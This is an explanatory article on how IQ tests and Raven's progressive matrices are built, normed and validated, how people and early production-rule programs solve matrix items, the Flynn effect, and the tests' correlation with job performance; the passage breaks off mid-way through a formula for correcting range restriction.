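# IQ tests and Raven's matrices as measures of intelligence, in people and in AI systems

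## What intelligence tests measure, and what makes a test valid

An intelligence test is a set of short problems with answers fixed in advance, which psychologists give to many people under the same conditions to compare them. The result is usually an intelligence quotient (IQ), a measure of where a person ranks among people of the same age. Schools, clinics, armies and employers have used such tests for more than a century. More recently, researchers have given the same questions, and puzzles modeled on them, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since the tests began, psychologists have argued over what a high score shows, and much of that argument also applies to AI systems.

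Modern intelligence testing began in 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon assembled thirty short tasks, ordered from easy to hard, to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Later versions compared each child with what most children of a given age could do. Today's IQ scores still compare people with others of their age, but they are no longer calculated by dividing "mental age" by actual age, the quotient that gave IQ its name.

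### From right answers to an IQ

Test makers write more questions, called items, than they need, try them out, and discard those that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. They then give the finished test to a norming sample, often a few thousand people chosen to resemble the whole population in age, sex, schooling and so on. Everyone who takes the test afterwards is ranked against people of the same age in that sample.

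Suppose a twelve-year-old answers 41 of 60 items correctly, and 90 percent of the twelve-year-olds in the sample answered fewer. The child stands at the 90th percentile. On the bell-shaped normal curve, the point with 90 percent of the area below it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). IQ scales put the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so:

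IQ = 100 + 15 × 1.28 ≈ 119

A sixteen-year-old with the same 41 right answers might be at only the 60th percentile of the older group, a quarter of a standard deviation above its average, and would get an IQ of 104.

An IQ is therefore a person's rank within their age group, converted to a numerical scale. Someone with an IQ of 120 does not have 20% more of any ability than someone with an IQ of 100. The bell curve is partly a result of this conversion, which gives the scores that shape whatever the distribution of raw scores. Since an AI system has no age group, any IQ reported for one relies on the rankings of people.

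### Correlation, g and fluid intelligence

Nearly all the evidence for the tests consists of correlations. A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1, knowing one measure lets you predict the other exactly, and at 0 it doesn't help you predict the other at all. At 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above the mean on the first measure average half a standard deviation above the mean on the second, though individuals vary widely.

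In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that the same pupils tended to do well in school subjects as different as French and mathematics. Experimental History's essay *Why aren't smart people happier?* rejects Spearman's interpretation but accepts the finding, and notes that others have replicated it many times. The pattern also appears in the 2012 international PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, which included a problem-solving test. Much of that test was interactive, with tasks in which pupils changed some variables and watched the effects. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with mathematics, 0.78 with science and 0.75 with reading (Kyllonen, 2018, *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving*).

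Spearman called what the tests share g, the general factor. Statisticians compute it by finding one number per person that, multiplied by a weight for each test, reproduces as much as possible of the correlations among the tests. So g is a summary of those correlations. Spearman believed that one underlying ability produced them. Separate abilities would produce similar correlations if they helped one another develop during childhood, since a child who reads well also learns more arithmetic from the textbook. Experimental History offers a third explanation, that the tests cover different subjects but all pose the same kind of problem, tidy and with an indisputable answer, so people who do well on one do well on the rest. We cannot tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

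In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general ability into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems that draw little on learned knowledge, and crystallized intelligence is the use of what a person has already learned. His student John Horn illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes do the patients wear? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x, add x shoes to the two shoes on each of (100 − x)/2 other patients, and get 100. A child who has never learned algebra can reason that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and the other half wear none, they average one each, like the one-legged patients, so the answer is 100. Raven's matrices, a test in which test-takers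 complete grids of patterns, is one of the most common measures of fluid intelligence.

### Reliability and the two kinds of validity

A test is reliable if it gives much the same result twice. Testers check this by giving it to the same people again, or by correlating scores on one half of the items with scores on the other. They also use the reliability to estimate the error in a single score. With a reliability of 0.91, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.91), or 4.5 IQ points, so a child who scored 119 could easily score 114 or 124 on another day.

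Unreliable measures also hide real relationships, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

If supervisors' ratings of workers have a reliability of 0.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.9, even a perfect relationship between ability and performance would produce a correlation of only about 0.67 between test scores and ratings. A middling correlation may therefore partly reflect how poorly the researchers measured the outcome.

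A reliable test is not necessarily valid. A bathroom scale gives consistent readings but would be a poor test of height. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as school grades or job performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the ability it claims to measure. Experimental History points out that people score higher on IQ tests when they are paid for right answers, so a score reflects willingness to try as well as ability to reason. This weakens the construct validity of a reasoning test, but it need not reduce criterion validity and might even increase it, because willingness to try also helps people at school and work. The same essay, despite its doubts, acknowledges that IQ scores predict how well people do at school and what kind of job they get.

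Both kinds of validity are specific to the population being tested. The correlations that support IQ tests come from studies of people, and they may not hold for a program that reaches its answers in a different way.

### When two groups' scores are comparable

Comparing two groups requires a further condition, measurement invariance: the test must measure the same thing in the same way in both. Psychologists usually state it through a simple model of each item:

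item score = intercept + loading × ability + error

When average ability is set at zero, the intercept is the expected score of a person with average ability. The loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability, and the error is everything else that affects the score, including luck.

Suppose an arithmetic item is written as a question about cricket. Among people of average ability, six in ten of those who grew up with the game get it right, but only four in ten of those who have never seen a match do. The item's intercept is therefore 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. On a test of ten such items, the second group will average two points lower although its arithmetic is just as good. An item's loading, which is how strongly scores on it rise with ability, can also differ between groups. If most of the second group guess, the item hardly separates the more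 able from the less able in that group, and a one-point gap no longer represents the same difference in ability as in the first. Researchers can compare the groups' averages only if the items measure the same ability in both groups and each item has the same loading and intercept in both. A stricter version also requires the errors to vary equally in both groups.

Defenders of the tests often answer the charge of bias with evidence about prediction. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement with 52 signatories, Gottfredson (1994) argues that the tests are not culturally biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans because IQ scores predict equally accurately for all of them, whatever their race or class. This is valuable evidence about criterion validity, but it doesn't establish invariance, because a biased test could still predict accurately if the outcome shared its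 bias, as it might.

### Well-defined problems and posed problems

Critics of the tests usually complain that life isn't like solving puzzles. They are making two separate points, about how clear a problem is and who came up with it.

The classic treatment of the first is by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. A problem is well structured, wrote Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, to the extent that it has some or all of six features:

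- a definite test of a proposed solution, which a machine could apply;
- a way of representing the start, the goal and every state in between;
- a way of representing the permitted moves, and any others the solver might consider;
- room in that representation for whatever the solver may learn about the problem;
- an accurate account of what each action does, if the problem involves acting on the world;
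- a practicable amount of computation and search for all of the above.

One problem that fits the description well is the old puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. Designing a house doesn't fit it well, because the architect starts with no definite test of a good house and no complete list of materials (Simon's list runs from wood to ice and camel hides). Nor does any model predict everything the finished building will do, such as doors sticking or roofs leaking, as Frank Lloyd Wright's did. Most later writers call the two kinds of problem "well-defined" and "ill-defined".

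Simon aimed to show that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Choosing a single chess move can look well structured, but playing a whole game cannot, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. An architect likewise spends any given hour on a fairly definite problem, such as designing a heating system that must hold 70 degrees Fahrenheit indoors against a known winter minimum. The architect then remembers or looks up the next requirement, which may upset the last solution. On this account, the problems people meet in the world are ill structured, and they become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into that preparation.

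The makers of an IQ test define its problems before anyone takes it. Whether this matters depends on how much defining a problem has in common with solving it. If Simon is right that people tackle a poorly defined problem largely as a series of well-defined ones, skill with well-defined problems should carry over, at least partly. Experimental History argues instead that the two kinds of problem require completely different skills, and that standardized tests can only measure skill with well-defined problems because their items need indisputable answers. The point about tests is fair to IQ tests but slightly overstated for standardized tests in general, since judges can rate an essay or a drawing without an answer key. The claim that the skills are completely different needs evidence, and critics of IQ tests have a construct-validity problem of their own. Kyllonen, who is sympathetic to teaching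 and testing "complex problem solving", leaves open whether the phrase names one skill or a set of unrelated activities that are all difficult.

The second idea is about where the problem comes from. The psychologist Jacob Getzels distinguished problems that someone else presents to the solver from those that the solver discovers or creates. Root-Bernstein's definition, in *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, is that finding a problem means identifying the most important and tractable problems among many. This requires judging what is worth doing and what one can hope to finish, which people have no chance to do in an IQ test.

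Psychologists have studied it far less than solving. For the years 1950 to 2015, Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, counted 16,848 publications with "problem solving" in the title and 125 with "problem finding". The vocabulary is also a mess. Abdulla and Cramond (2019), in *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy*, turned up at least 13 terms for finding a problem in 199 articles. Their own scheme sorts the varieties of problem finding partly by how ill-defined the problem is, and Abdulla's thesis sets the well-defined problems that schools present against ill-defined real ones that people must formulate or discover. That pairing is natural enough, but the two distinctions cut across each other:

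| | Well-defined | Ill-defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Posed by someone else** | Picking the missing piece of a pattern grid | Drawing up a fair housing policy because the city council has asked for one |
| **Found by the solver** | Spotting a pattern in the whole numbers and setting out to prove it | Choosing objects for a still life and deciding what the drawing should do with them |

The planners' task is stated as fully as an exam question, but careful wording would not make it well-defined. Rittel and Webber (1973) called such problems "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued that policy problems have no definitive description, and that a society with many outlooks has no undisputed public good to check a solution against.

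In the mathematician's case, by contrast, a proof would settle the question, but nobody had asked it. *Can We Solve the Problem Solving Problem Without Posing the Problem Posing* (1992), a chapter on mathematics teaching, argues that schools almost entirely neglect problem posing, even though progress in mathematics and science depends on it. edCircuit's *Connecting Creativity and Problem Finding & Solving* gives the everyday example of Sudoku, which Howard Garns created, giving people a new problem to solve. The still life comes from a 1960s experiment with art students, which Sawyer describes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*.

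IQ tests belong in the top left cell of the table. A score is informative about the other three cells only if people's performance in the top left cell correlates with their performance in the others.

### The strongest claim for the tests

Linda Gottfredson, a professor of educational psychology, drafted the statement with 52 signatories during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and American society by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The *Wall Street Journal* printed it that December. Gottfredson and the other signatories define intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. They say it is not just book learning or "test-taking smarts", but a broader capacity for making sense of one's surroundings and "figuring out" what to do. They also say that intelligence tests measure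 it well.

"Mainstream Science on Intelligence" claims that IQ is related to important educational, occupational, economic and social outcomes, probably more strongly than any other single measurable human trait. It calls the relation very strong in education and military training, moderate in social competence and modest in law-abidingness. Its eleventh item says that the practical advantages of a higher IQ grow as settings become more novel, ambiguous, changing or unpredictable. If IQ tests measured only skill at well-defined puzzles, we would expect the advantage to shrink in those settings.

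How much weight the signatures add is debatable. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign, gave them a few days and no chance to revise the text, and had 100 replies by the deadline. Of the 48 who declined, 7 thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 gave other reasons or none. Some of those 30 agreed with the content but disliked the format or feared the consequences of signing. An American Psychological Association task force was more guarded in its 1996 report, which also discussed theories that there are several intelligences and that standard tests capture only a few of them. The statement also covers average differences between racial groups and allows that genes might contribute to them, a view that mainstream science now regards as discredited. Its claims about what scores predict for individuals do not depend on that view.

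The signatories' position on finding problems, the bottom row of the table, is less clear. They say that the tests do not measure creativity and are not meant to, which seems to exclude finding problems from their claim. But they also count "figuring out" what to do as part of the intelligence that the tests measure well, and that phrase fairly describes finding problems when nobody has said what needs doing.

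## Raven's matrices: how people solve them and what a score shows

How people solve short puzzles partly determines whether the puzzles can measure a capacity as broad as the one Gottfredson and the other signatories describe. Psychologists have studied how people solve puzzles most closely with Raven's matrices. Each item is a pattern or grid of patterns with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece from six or eight options. Because the items contain no words, psychologists often choose the test for children, elderly people and patients who might struggle with a verbal one.

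John Raven, a student of Spearman's, developed the matrices with the geneticist Lionel Penrose and described them in print with him in 1936. Raven was studying how much heredity and environment contribute to mental ability, and found the existing tests cumbersome to give and hard to interpret. He published the standard form in 1938. It has 60 items in five sets of 12, and the items get harder within each set. An easier form with coloured backgrounds suits children from five to eleven. The Advanced Progressive Matrices, with an introductory set of 12 items and a main set of 36, can distinguish among university students. From 1942 everyone who entered the British armed forces took a 20-minute version of the standard form, and many other armies adopted the test.

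Spearman thought that g involved the "eduction of relations", or working out how things are related. Raven designed the matrices to measure that ability, and a companion vocabulary test to measure how well people store and reproduce information. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), who had access to Raven's private notes, report in *What One Intelligence Test Measures* that he planned six kinds of problem and ranked them by difficulty, relying on intuition and clinical experience. His notes describe the problems but not the mental steps that solve them. The editors of later versions chose which items to keep, and how to order them, by how many people got them wrong. The test was therefore in use for decades before anyone had a detailed account of how people solve it.

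### Working through an item

Here is an invented item of the same kind. Each cell holds an outline shape with some dots inside.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | circle, 1 dot | star, 2 dots | cross, 3 dots |
| **Row 2** | cross, 2 dots | circle, 3 dots | star, 4 dots |
| **Row 3** | star, 3 dots | cross, 4 dots | ? |

The eight options are a circle with 3, 4, 5 or 6 dots, a star with 4 or 5, and a cross with 3 or 5.

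A solver might start by comparing the first two cells of the top row. In the second cell, a star has replaced the circle, and there is one more dot. In the third, a cross has replaced the star, and there is again one more dot. The solver now has a guess about the dots (1, 2, 3) and another about the shapes (circle, star, cross).

The second row shows that both guesses were too specific. Its dots run 2, 3, 4, so the rule for dots must be "one more than the cell to the left", whatever the starting number. Its shapes come in a different order, so the rule for shapes must be "one of each in every row". The third row already has a star and a cross, with 3 and 4 dots, so the missing cell is a circle with 5 dots.

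Finding only the rule about shapes would leave four circles to choose from, and finding only the rule about dots would leave three options with five dots. Raven's wrong options often fit one rule but break another, so a wrong answer can show which rule the test-taker missed.

### What solvers look at and say

Carpenter and colleagues put 34 of the advanced items on a screen for 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They recorded where the students looked, 60 times a second, and had them think aloud. Another 22 students worked in silence on 40 items, some of them from the standard form, and explained each answer afterwards. Five types of rule were enough to describe nearly all the items:

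- **Constant in a row:** a feature stays the same across a row but changes from row to row.
- **Quantitative progression:** a number, size or position changes by a regular step, as the dots do in the invented item.
- **Addition or subtraction:** the third cell combines the figures in the first two, or shows what remains of one after removing the other.
- **Distribution of three values:** each row contains one of each of three things, as with the circle, star and cross.
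- **Distribution of two values:** a figure appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the third.

Students had the most trouble with the last type because it requires matching a figure with an empty space. People naturally assume that every figure in one cell matches a figure in the next.

It can also be hard to tell which figures belong together. One of the harder items has rectangles, curves and straight lines in every row. To find the pattern, the solver has to group the figures by direction rather than by shape. The same two rules then apply to the horizontal figures and to the vertical ones. In 74% of the errors on items with misleading cues like these, the students' comments showed a wrong grouping or a failure to find one.

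Both good and poor solvers worked piecemeal, comparing neighbouring cells, stating a rule, and then going back along the row to find the next. They looked along a row (or, less often, a column) an average of about 7 times on items with one rule, 11 times on items with two rules of the same type, and 25 times on items with three. They also compared pairs of cells back and forth more often, but each comparison was no longer. Hard items therefore involved the same simple step as easy ones, with far more steps to organise. Students got an average of 16% of one-rule items wrong, and 59% of items with three or four rules. The number of rules, not counting constant rules, accounted for 57% of the variation in difficulty among the items.

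The best solvers also tended to describe the rules as changes rather than as lists of contents. If the arrows in a row point to twelve, four and eight o'clock, a solver can say that each row has one arrow pointing in each direction, or that the arrow turns by a third of a circle at each step. Both descriptions are enough to find the missing arrow, but with the second a solver can work it out from any one of the others. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed contents, while the lowest scorers did both equally often.

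### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to test whether these processes were enough to produce the students' scores. Both programs consist of if-then rules, called productions, that run whenever their conditions match the contents of the program's working memory.

The simpler program, FAIRAVEN, has 121 productions. It compares neighbouring cells, pairs up figures that have the same name, and tests for every type of rule except the distribution of two values. It solved 23 of the 34 items, the same number as the median student. Some of its failures involved figures with no partner, and others involved figures it had paired wrongly, because it could not go back and try another pairing. When several rules came up at once, it worked on them all together and could not keep track of them.

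BETTERAVEN has the missing rule type and can pair a figure with an empty space. It also has a "goal monitor" of 15 productions, which divides the item into subgoals, works on one rule at a time, records what is done and backs up after a wrong guess. It solved 32 items, as many as the best student. The remaining two fitted none of the five rule types.

The researchers then damaged BETTERAVEN to see which of the additions mattered:

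| Program | Items solved, of 34 |
|---|---|
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN, holding at most five rules before it loses track of its goals | 28 |
| BETTERAVEN, holding at most four | 24 |
| BETTERAVEN, holding at most three | 21 |
| BETTERAVEN without the distribution of two values | 23 |

Carpenter and colleagues concluded that everyone solves the matrices by breaking them into small pieces, and that people differ in how well they manage the resulting goals and in how abstract a relation they can see. Goal management, which means keeping track of several rules and subgoals, is the more original part of their account. Results from the damaged programs show that it could matter a great deal, but not that it matters more than abstraction, because removing one abstract rule eliminated BETTERAVEN's whole advantage. The nine items affected also tended to contain several rules,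 so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Better evidence about goals comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pyramid of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move all the others, which requires first moving all but the largest of those, and so on. The researchers taught 45 students this strategy in advance, so the students mostly just had to carry it out without losing their place. Errors on the Tower of Hanoi correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's. With so few students, the true correlation could be from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the measured one fell to 0.57 without the nine lowest scorers. Even 0.57 is high for two tasks that look nothing alike. But the Tower of Hanoi is also a well-defined problem, and the students were given the method. The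 result supports the view that Raven's measures a general skill at keeping complicated plans in order, but it provides little evidence about deciding what the problem is.

People did much of the programs' work in advance. The programs could not see the figures, so a separate group of people described them and the researchers turned the descriptions into code ("a diamond and a vertical dark line", for instance). The researchers also wrote the types of rule into the programs. Carpenter and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their account of why students differ, since every student could see the shapes and had described most of the rule types correctly on some item. That is a fair answer about students. Still, in 1990 a program that could do nothing else matched the median Carnegie Mellon student on an intelligence test, with 23 right answers. A student with that score can probably do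 many other things that require reasoning.

### How close Raven's comes to pure g

Psychologists have long treated Raven's as the best single test of g. The best-known evidence comes from Marshalek, Lohman and Snow, who gave a large battery of tests to 241 high-school students and plotted the tests so that those with high correlations were close together. Raven's was near the centre, beside other complex reasoning tests such as completing a series of letters. Simpler tests were towards the edge, in separate clusters for words, numbers and shapes. Other data sets gave much the same pattern. The psychologist Arthur Jensen even said that Raven's measures "g and little else".

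In *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence*, Gignac (2015) rejects the claim that Raven's is a pure measure of general intelligence (g). For the claim to hold, Raven's would have to correlate very highly with g, share nothing further with a narrower group of tests, such as spatial ones, and involve almost no skill specific to the test. Gignac describes the earlier factor analyses as very mixed.

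It helps to put a number on "remarkably high". The differences among people's scores have four possible sources:

g + narrower group ability + skill specific to the test + error = 100%

When people take the 36-item set twice, their scores correlate at about 0.87, so roughly 13% of the variation is measurement error. If g accounted for all the rest, scores would correlate with g at √0.87, or about 0.93.

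The largest body of evidence on what Raven's correlates with comes from *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022), which combined 142 studies with a total of 26,848 participants, all of whom took some version of the advanced test. The paper grouped the studies by time limit. The standard limit is 40 minutes for 36 items, or 67 seconds each, but many researchers allow less. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the average observed correlation, then the estimate after correcting for the unreliability of Raven's.

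| Other test | Slow or untimed | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial visualization | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.53 / 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.46 |
| Verbal ability | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| Working memory | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.36 |
| Simple speed tasks that load memory | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.52 |
| Other tests of fluid intelligence | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
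| IQ | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.69 |

Tatel and colleagues take the high correlations with spatial visualization, the ability to picture and manipulate shapes, as evidence against "g and little else". On its own this argument doesn't work. If g were the only thing that two tests shared, then:

correlation between the tests = (first test's correlation with g) × (second test's correlation with g)

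A pure measure of g would also correlate highly with spatial tests that measured g well, so the difference between the spatial and verbal correlations is more informative. Under standard conditions, the corrected correlation is 0.57 with spatial visualization but only 0.33 with verbal ability. Verbal tests usually measure g about as well as spatial ones, so a pure measure of g should not correlate so much more strongly with the spatial tests. Raven's probably measures some skill at handling shapes as well as g.

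The bottom row supports the same conclusion. IQ tests sample many abilities, so their scores should be close to g, but they correlate with Raven's much less than they would if Raven's were a pure measure of g. However, the standard and fast groups had only three studies each, and samples with a narrow range of ability, such as university students, make correlations look smaller than they are in the whole population. Still, the evidence suggests that Raven's is a good measure of g but not a pure one, and that several different tests would give a better estimate of a person's g.

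Tatel and colleagues mainly studied the effect of giving people less time. They argue that hurried test-takers switch strategies and use a different mix of abilities. The evidence is good for simple speed tasks that rely on memory, such as matching digits to symbols from a key, because their correlation with Raven's rises steadily as the time shrinks, with or without the correction. The evidence is much weaker for spatial visualization. Its observed correlation with Raven's is practically the same in the standard and fast conditions (0.52 and 0.53), and the apparent jump to 0.70 appears only after the correction, with a margin of error from 0.31 to 0.89.

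Shortening the test has a more predictable effect, which is to make each person's score less precise. Tatel and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.68 for the popular 12-item versions. That implies a typical error of 8.4 IQ points in a single score, compared with 5.5 for the full 36-item test. A short form can be adequate for comparing the averages of large groups, but it is a poor basis for decisions about one person.

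### Practice and coaching

A test of reasoning about new problems measures that ability less well when the problems are familiar. Children who take the same IQ test a second time usually gain five or six points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. On Raven's, people also do some of their learning during the test, because the early items teach the types of rule that the later ones combine. It is uncertain how much this affects scores. Bors and Stokes, who designed one of the short forms, found that people who had worked through all 12 introductory items did not do significantly better on the short form than people who had seen only two examples.

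Practice doesn't change how people rank if everyone gains the same number of points. When Bors and Vigneau gave the advanced test to 67 adults and again 45 days later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. Practice can make the ranking misleading when only some people have practised, for instance when some job applicants have bought a book of matrices and others have never seen one.

Coaching can raise scores by teaching a method. Lawson and Kirby taught sixth-graders a general strategy much like the one FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN use, and the children's scores on the introductory set improved. Carpenter and colleagues expect extensive practice or instruction to have this effect because managing goals becomes routine. A coached child may therefore get a high score without being any better at organising an unfamiliar task.

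In one case, though, coaching seems to have made the test more valid. People with low scores often turn to the answer options early and try to eliminate some, instead of working out the rules first. This can succeed without much reasoning. In the invented item, circles are the most common shape among the options and five is the most common number of dots, so someone who never looked at the grid could still pick the right answer. Larson, Alderton and Kaupp gave 425 US Navy recruits Raven's problems as part of a training programme designed to discourage such methods. Among the low scorers, the correlation between Raven's and a broad aptitude test rose from 0.08 to 0.43. It did not change among the high scorers, who presumably were already analysing the grids. Before the training, a low score could mean either weak reasoning or a poor approach.

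### The rise in scores

Publishers update the norms of an IQ test every decade or two and set the new average to 100. When people take both an old and a new version, they nearly always score higher on the old norms. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn documented this rise in scores over time in many countries, and Herrnstein and Murray named it the Flynn effect in *The Bell Curve*.

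Some of Flynn's best evidence came from military records, because armies had tested whole generations of young men and kept the raw scores. Dutch conscripts' average score on a Raven's-type test rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. British children gained 14 points on Raven's between 1942 and 2008. In the United States the average gain on IQ tests has been about 3 points per decade, while in some countries it has been 7 or 8, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. In *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide*, Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris (2019) compiled average scores on the three forms of Raven's from 744 samples, covering 1950 to 2014. They regard the gains as well supported, though perhaps dependent on age and the type of country.

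Flynn found gains of this size hard to believe. By definition, about 2% of people reach an IQ of 130. Taken literally, a 20-point rise in the average meant that a quarter of the Dutch conscripts of 1982 were as bright as the top 2% or so of 1952, and that the average man of 1952 would have had an IQ of 80 by the later norms. Flynn saw no sign of the cultural renaissance that such an increase in intelligence should have produced. In 1987 he concluded that the tests measure a minor sort of "abstract problem-solving ability" with little practical significance.

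His argument is strong against reading IQ as an absolute quantity of intelligence but weaker against using it to predict how people of the same generation will do, since a rise shared by everybody doesn't change their ranking. Flynn later abandoned the 1987 view and came to think that modern schooling, work and technology had accustomed far more people to thinking in abstract categories. When a tester asks what a dog and a rabbit have in common, people today tend to answer that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 was more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is just as true but earns less credit.

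If Flynn is right about this, the two generations are not taking the test in the same way, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Researchers, including Jelte Wicherts and colleagues in 2004, have checked for this with factor analysis, the family of methods that produces g. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) sums up such studies as showing that people with the same underlying ability get different scores on the same test depending on when they were born. A gain in points therefore can't be taken as an equal gain in ability.

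Fox and Mitchum wanted to know what had changed in people's thinking. In 2013 they proposed that later generations are better at matching things that are alike only in an abstract way, and reported evidence for it, but their data mixed up generation with age. The 2014 paper separates the two by comparing people of the same age, born about 20 years apart, who had completed series of letters and of words (the months, mainly). Take these two items:

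- a y b y c y d y …
- a b b a c d d c e f f …

In the first item, the y repeats and the other letters follow the alphabet, so the answer is e. The answer to the second is also e, but the solver has to see that e, c and a have the same role, opening and closing a group of four, although they are different letters. Fox and Mitchum classified all 60 items by how abstract a match they required. As predicted, later-born people were better at the abstract matches than earlier-born people of the same overall ability.

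This fits Flynn's later view well, although letters and months are more concrete than the relations in the hardest matrices. It also changes how the 1990 simulations can be interpreted. Nearly all the Carnegie Mellon students could recognise most of the types of rule, so they differed largely in how many rules they could keep track of. Their great-grandparents may have had equally good memories but been less used to looking for abstract rules. As Fox and Mitchum point out, an explanation of why people differ within one population need not explain why two populations differ, even if both take the same test and produce a similar spread of scores.

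There are several rival explanations, none of them sufficient alone:

- **Schooling.** Stuart Ritchie and his team reviewed nearly 30 studies of some 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. But American gains hardly shrink when one compares older and younger people with similar amounts of schooling.
- **Familiarity with tests.** Since repeating the identical test adds only five or six points, general familiarity can hardly account for 20.
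- **Nutrition.** People grew taller over the same period. Spanish children gained 9.7 points in 30 years, mostly in the lower half of the distribution, where poor diet is likeliest. Yet the Dutch conscripts of 1962, who were in the womb or newly born around the famine of 1944, show no dip at all.
- **Pictures and screens.** Film, television and computer games may have trained people in visual analysis, which would help to explain large gains on Raven's in particular.

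Some of these are compatible with Fox and Mitchum's account. For example, people could have acquired the habit of looking for abstract rules at school, and what pupils learn there may have changed more than how long they stay.

Researchers also disagree about what it means that scores have risen more on some tests than on others. Pietschnig and Voracek, who combined studies of nearly 4 million people in 2015, put the gain at about 4 points per decade on tests of fluid intelligence and 2 on tests of crystallized intelligence. *To g or Not to g?* sets out two views of such differences. One side calls the Flynn effect "hollow", arguing that people have improved at particular kinds of question without becoming more intelligent in general. The other side expects uneven gains even from a real improvement, because better conditions allow people to specialise.

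The rise in scores may now be ending in some places. Pietschnig and Voracek found that it had slowed in recent decades, although a smaller analysis by Trahan and colleagues a year earlier had found no slowdown on the main individually given IQ tests. Researchers in several developed countries have reported falling scores since the 1990s, and *It Runs in the Family* describes a possible slowdown or reversal in parts of the world. A fall is as hard to interpret as a rise. Some of it may come from outdated questions, such as vocabulary items that use words people no longer use. Raven's has no words, but if earlier generations gained points by learning to look for a certain kind of rule, later ones could lose points by getting less practice at it.

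## Test scores, job performance and satisfaction with life

Whatever caused the rise in scores, the tests may still predict which people of the same generation do better outside the testing room. Job performance is a good way to check, because most jobs include some tasks that come with clear instructions and some that don't. Psychologists have given tests of general mental ability, which are closely related to IQ tests, to tens of thousands of workers and compared their scores with their job performance, usually as rated by supervisors.

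For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51. It comes from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which later papers have cited more than 6,500 times. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22, based only on studies from this century (153 samples and 40,740 people).

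| Estimate | Correlation before corrections | After corrections | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 review | 0.28 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 2022 revision | 0.24 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.16 | 0.22 | 57% |

The last column is about two people picked at random. It uses the corrected correlation, r, and assumes that test scores and job performance both follow the normal curve:

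chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from the gap between the two people's scores and the gap between their performances, which are also normally distributed and correlate at r. With suitable axes, the possible pairs of gaps form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. In a fraction arccos(r)/π of those directions, the gaps have opposite signs, meaning that the lower scorer is the better worker. Even on the 1998 estimate, this happens in one pair out of three, so choosing the higher scorer is right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss.

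### The two corrections

The corrected figures are much further apart than the raw ones, so a lot depends on the corrections.

One correction is for unreliable ratings of job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 or 0.6. To adjust for this, researchers divide the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability.

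Hunter's 1983 analysis, the source of the 0.51, started from an observed correlation of 0.28. He assumed a reliability of 0.60, and correcting for it gives 0.28 / √0.60, or 0.36. He did not correct for errors in the test itself, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

The other correction is for range restriction. Researchers can only observe the performance of people who got the job. If a firm hires only high scorers, it has no low scorers on its staff to compare them with, and within the narrow range that remains, effort, experience and luck account for more of the differences between workers. The correlation among employees is therefore lower than it would be among all applicants. The correction depends on U, the standard deviation of scores among the applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired:

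corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

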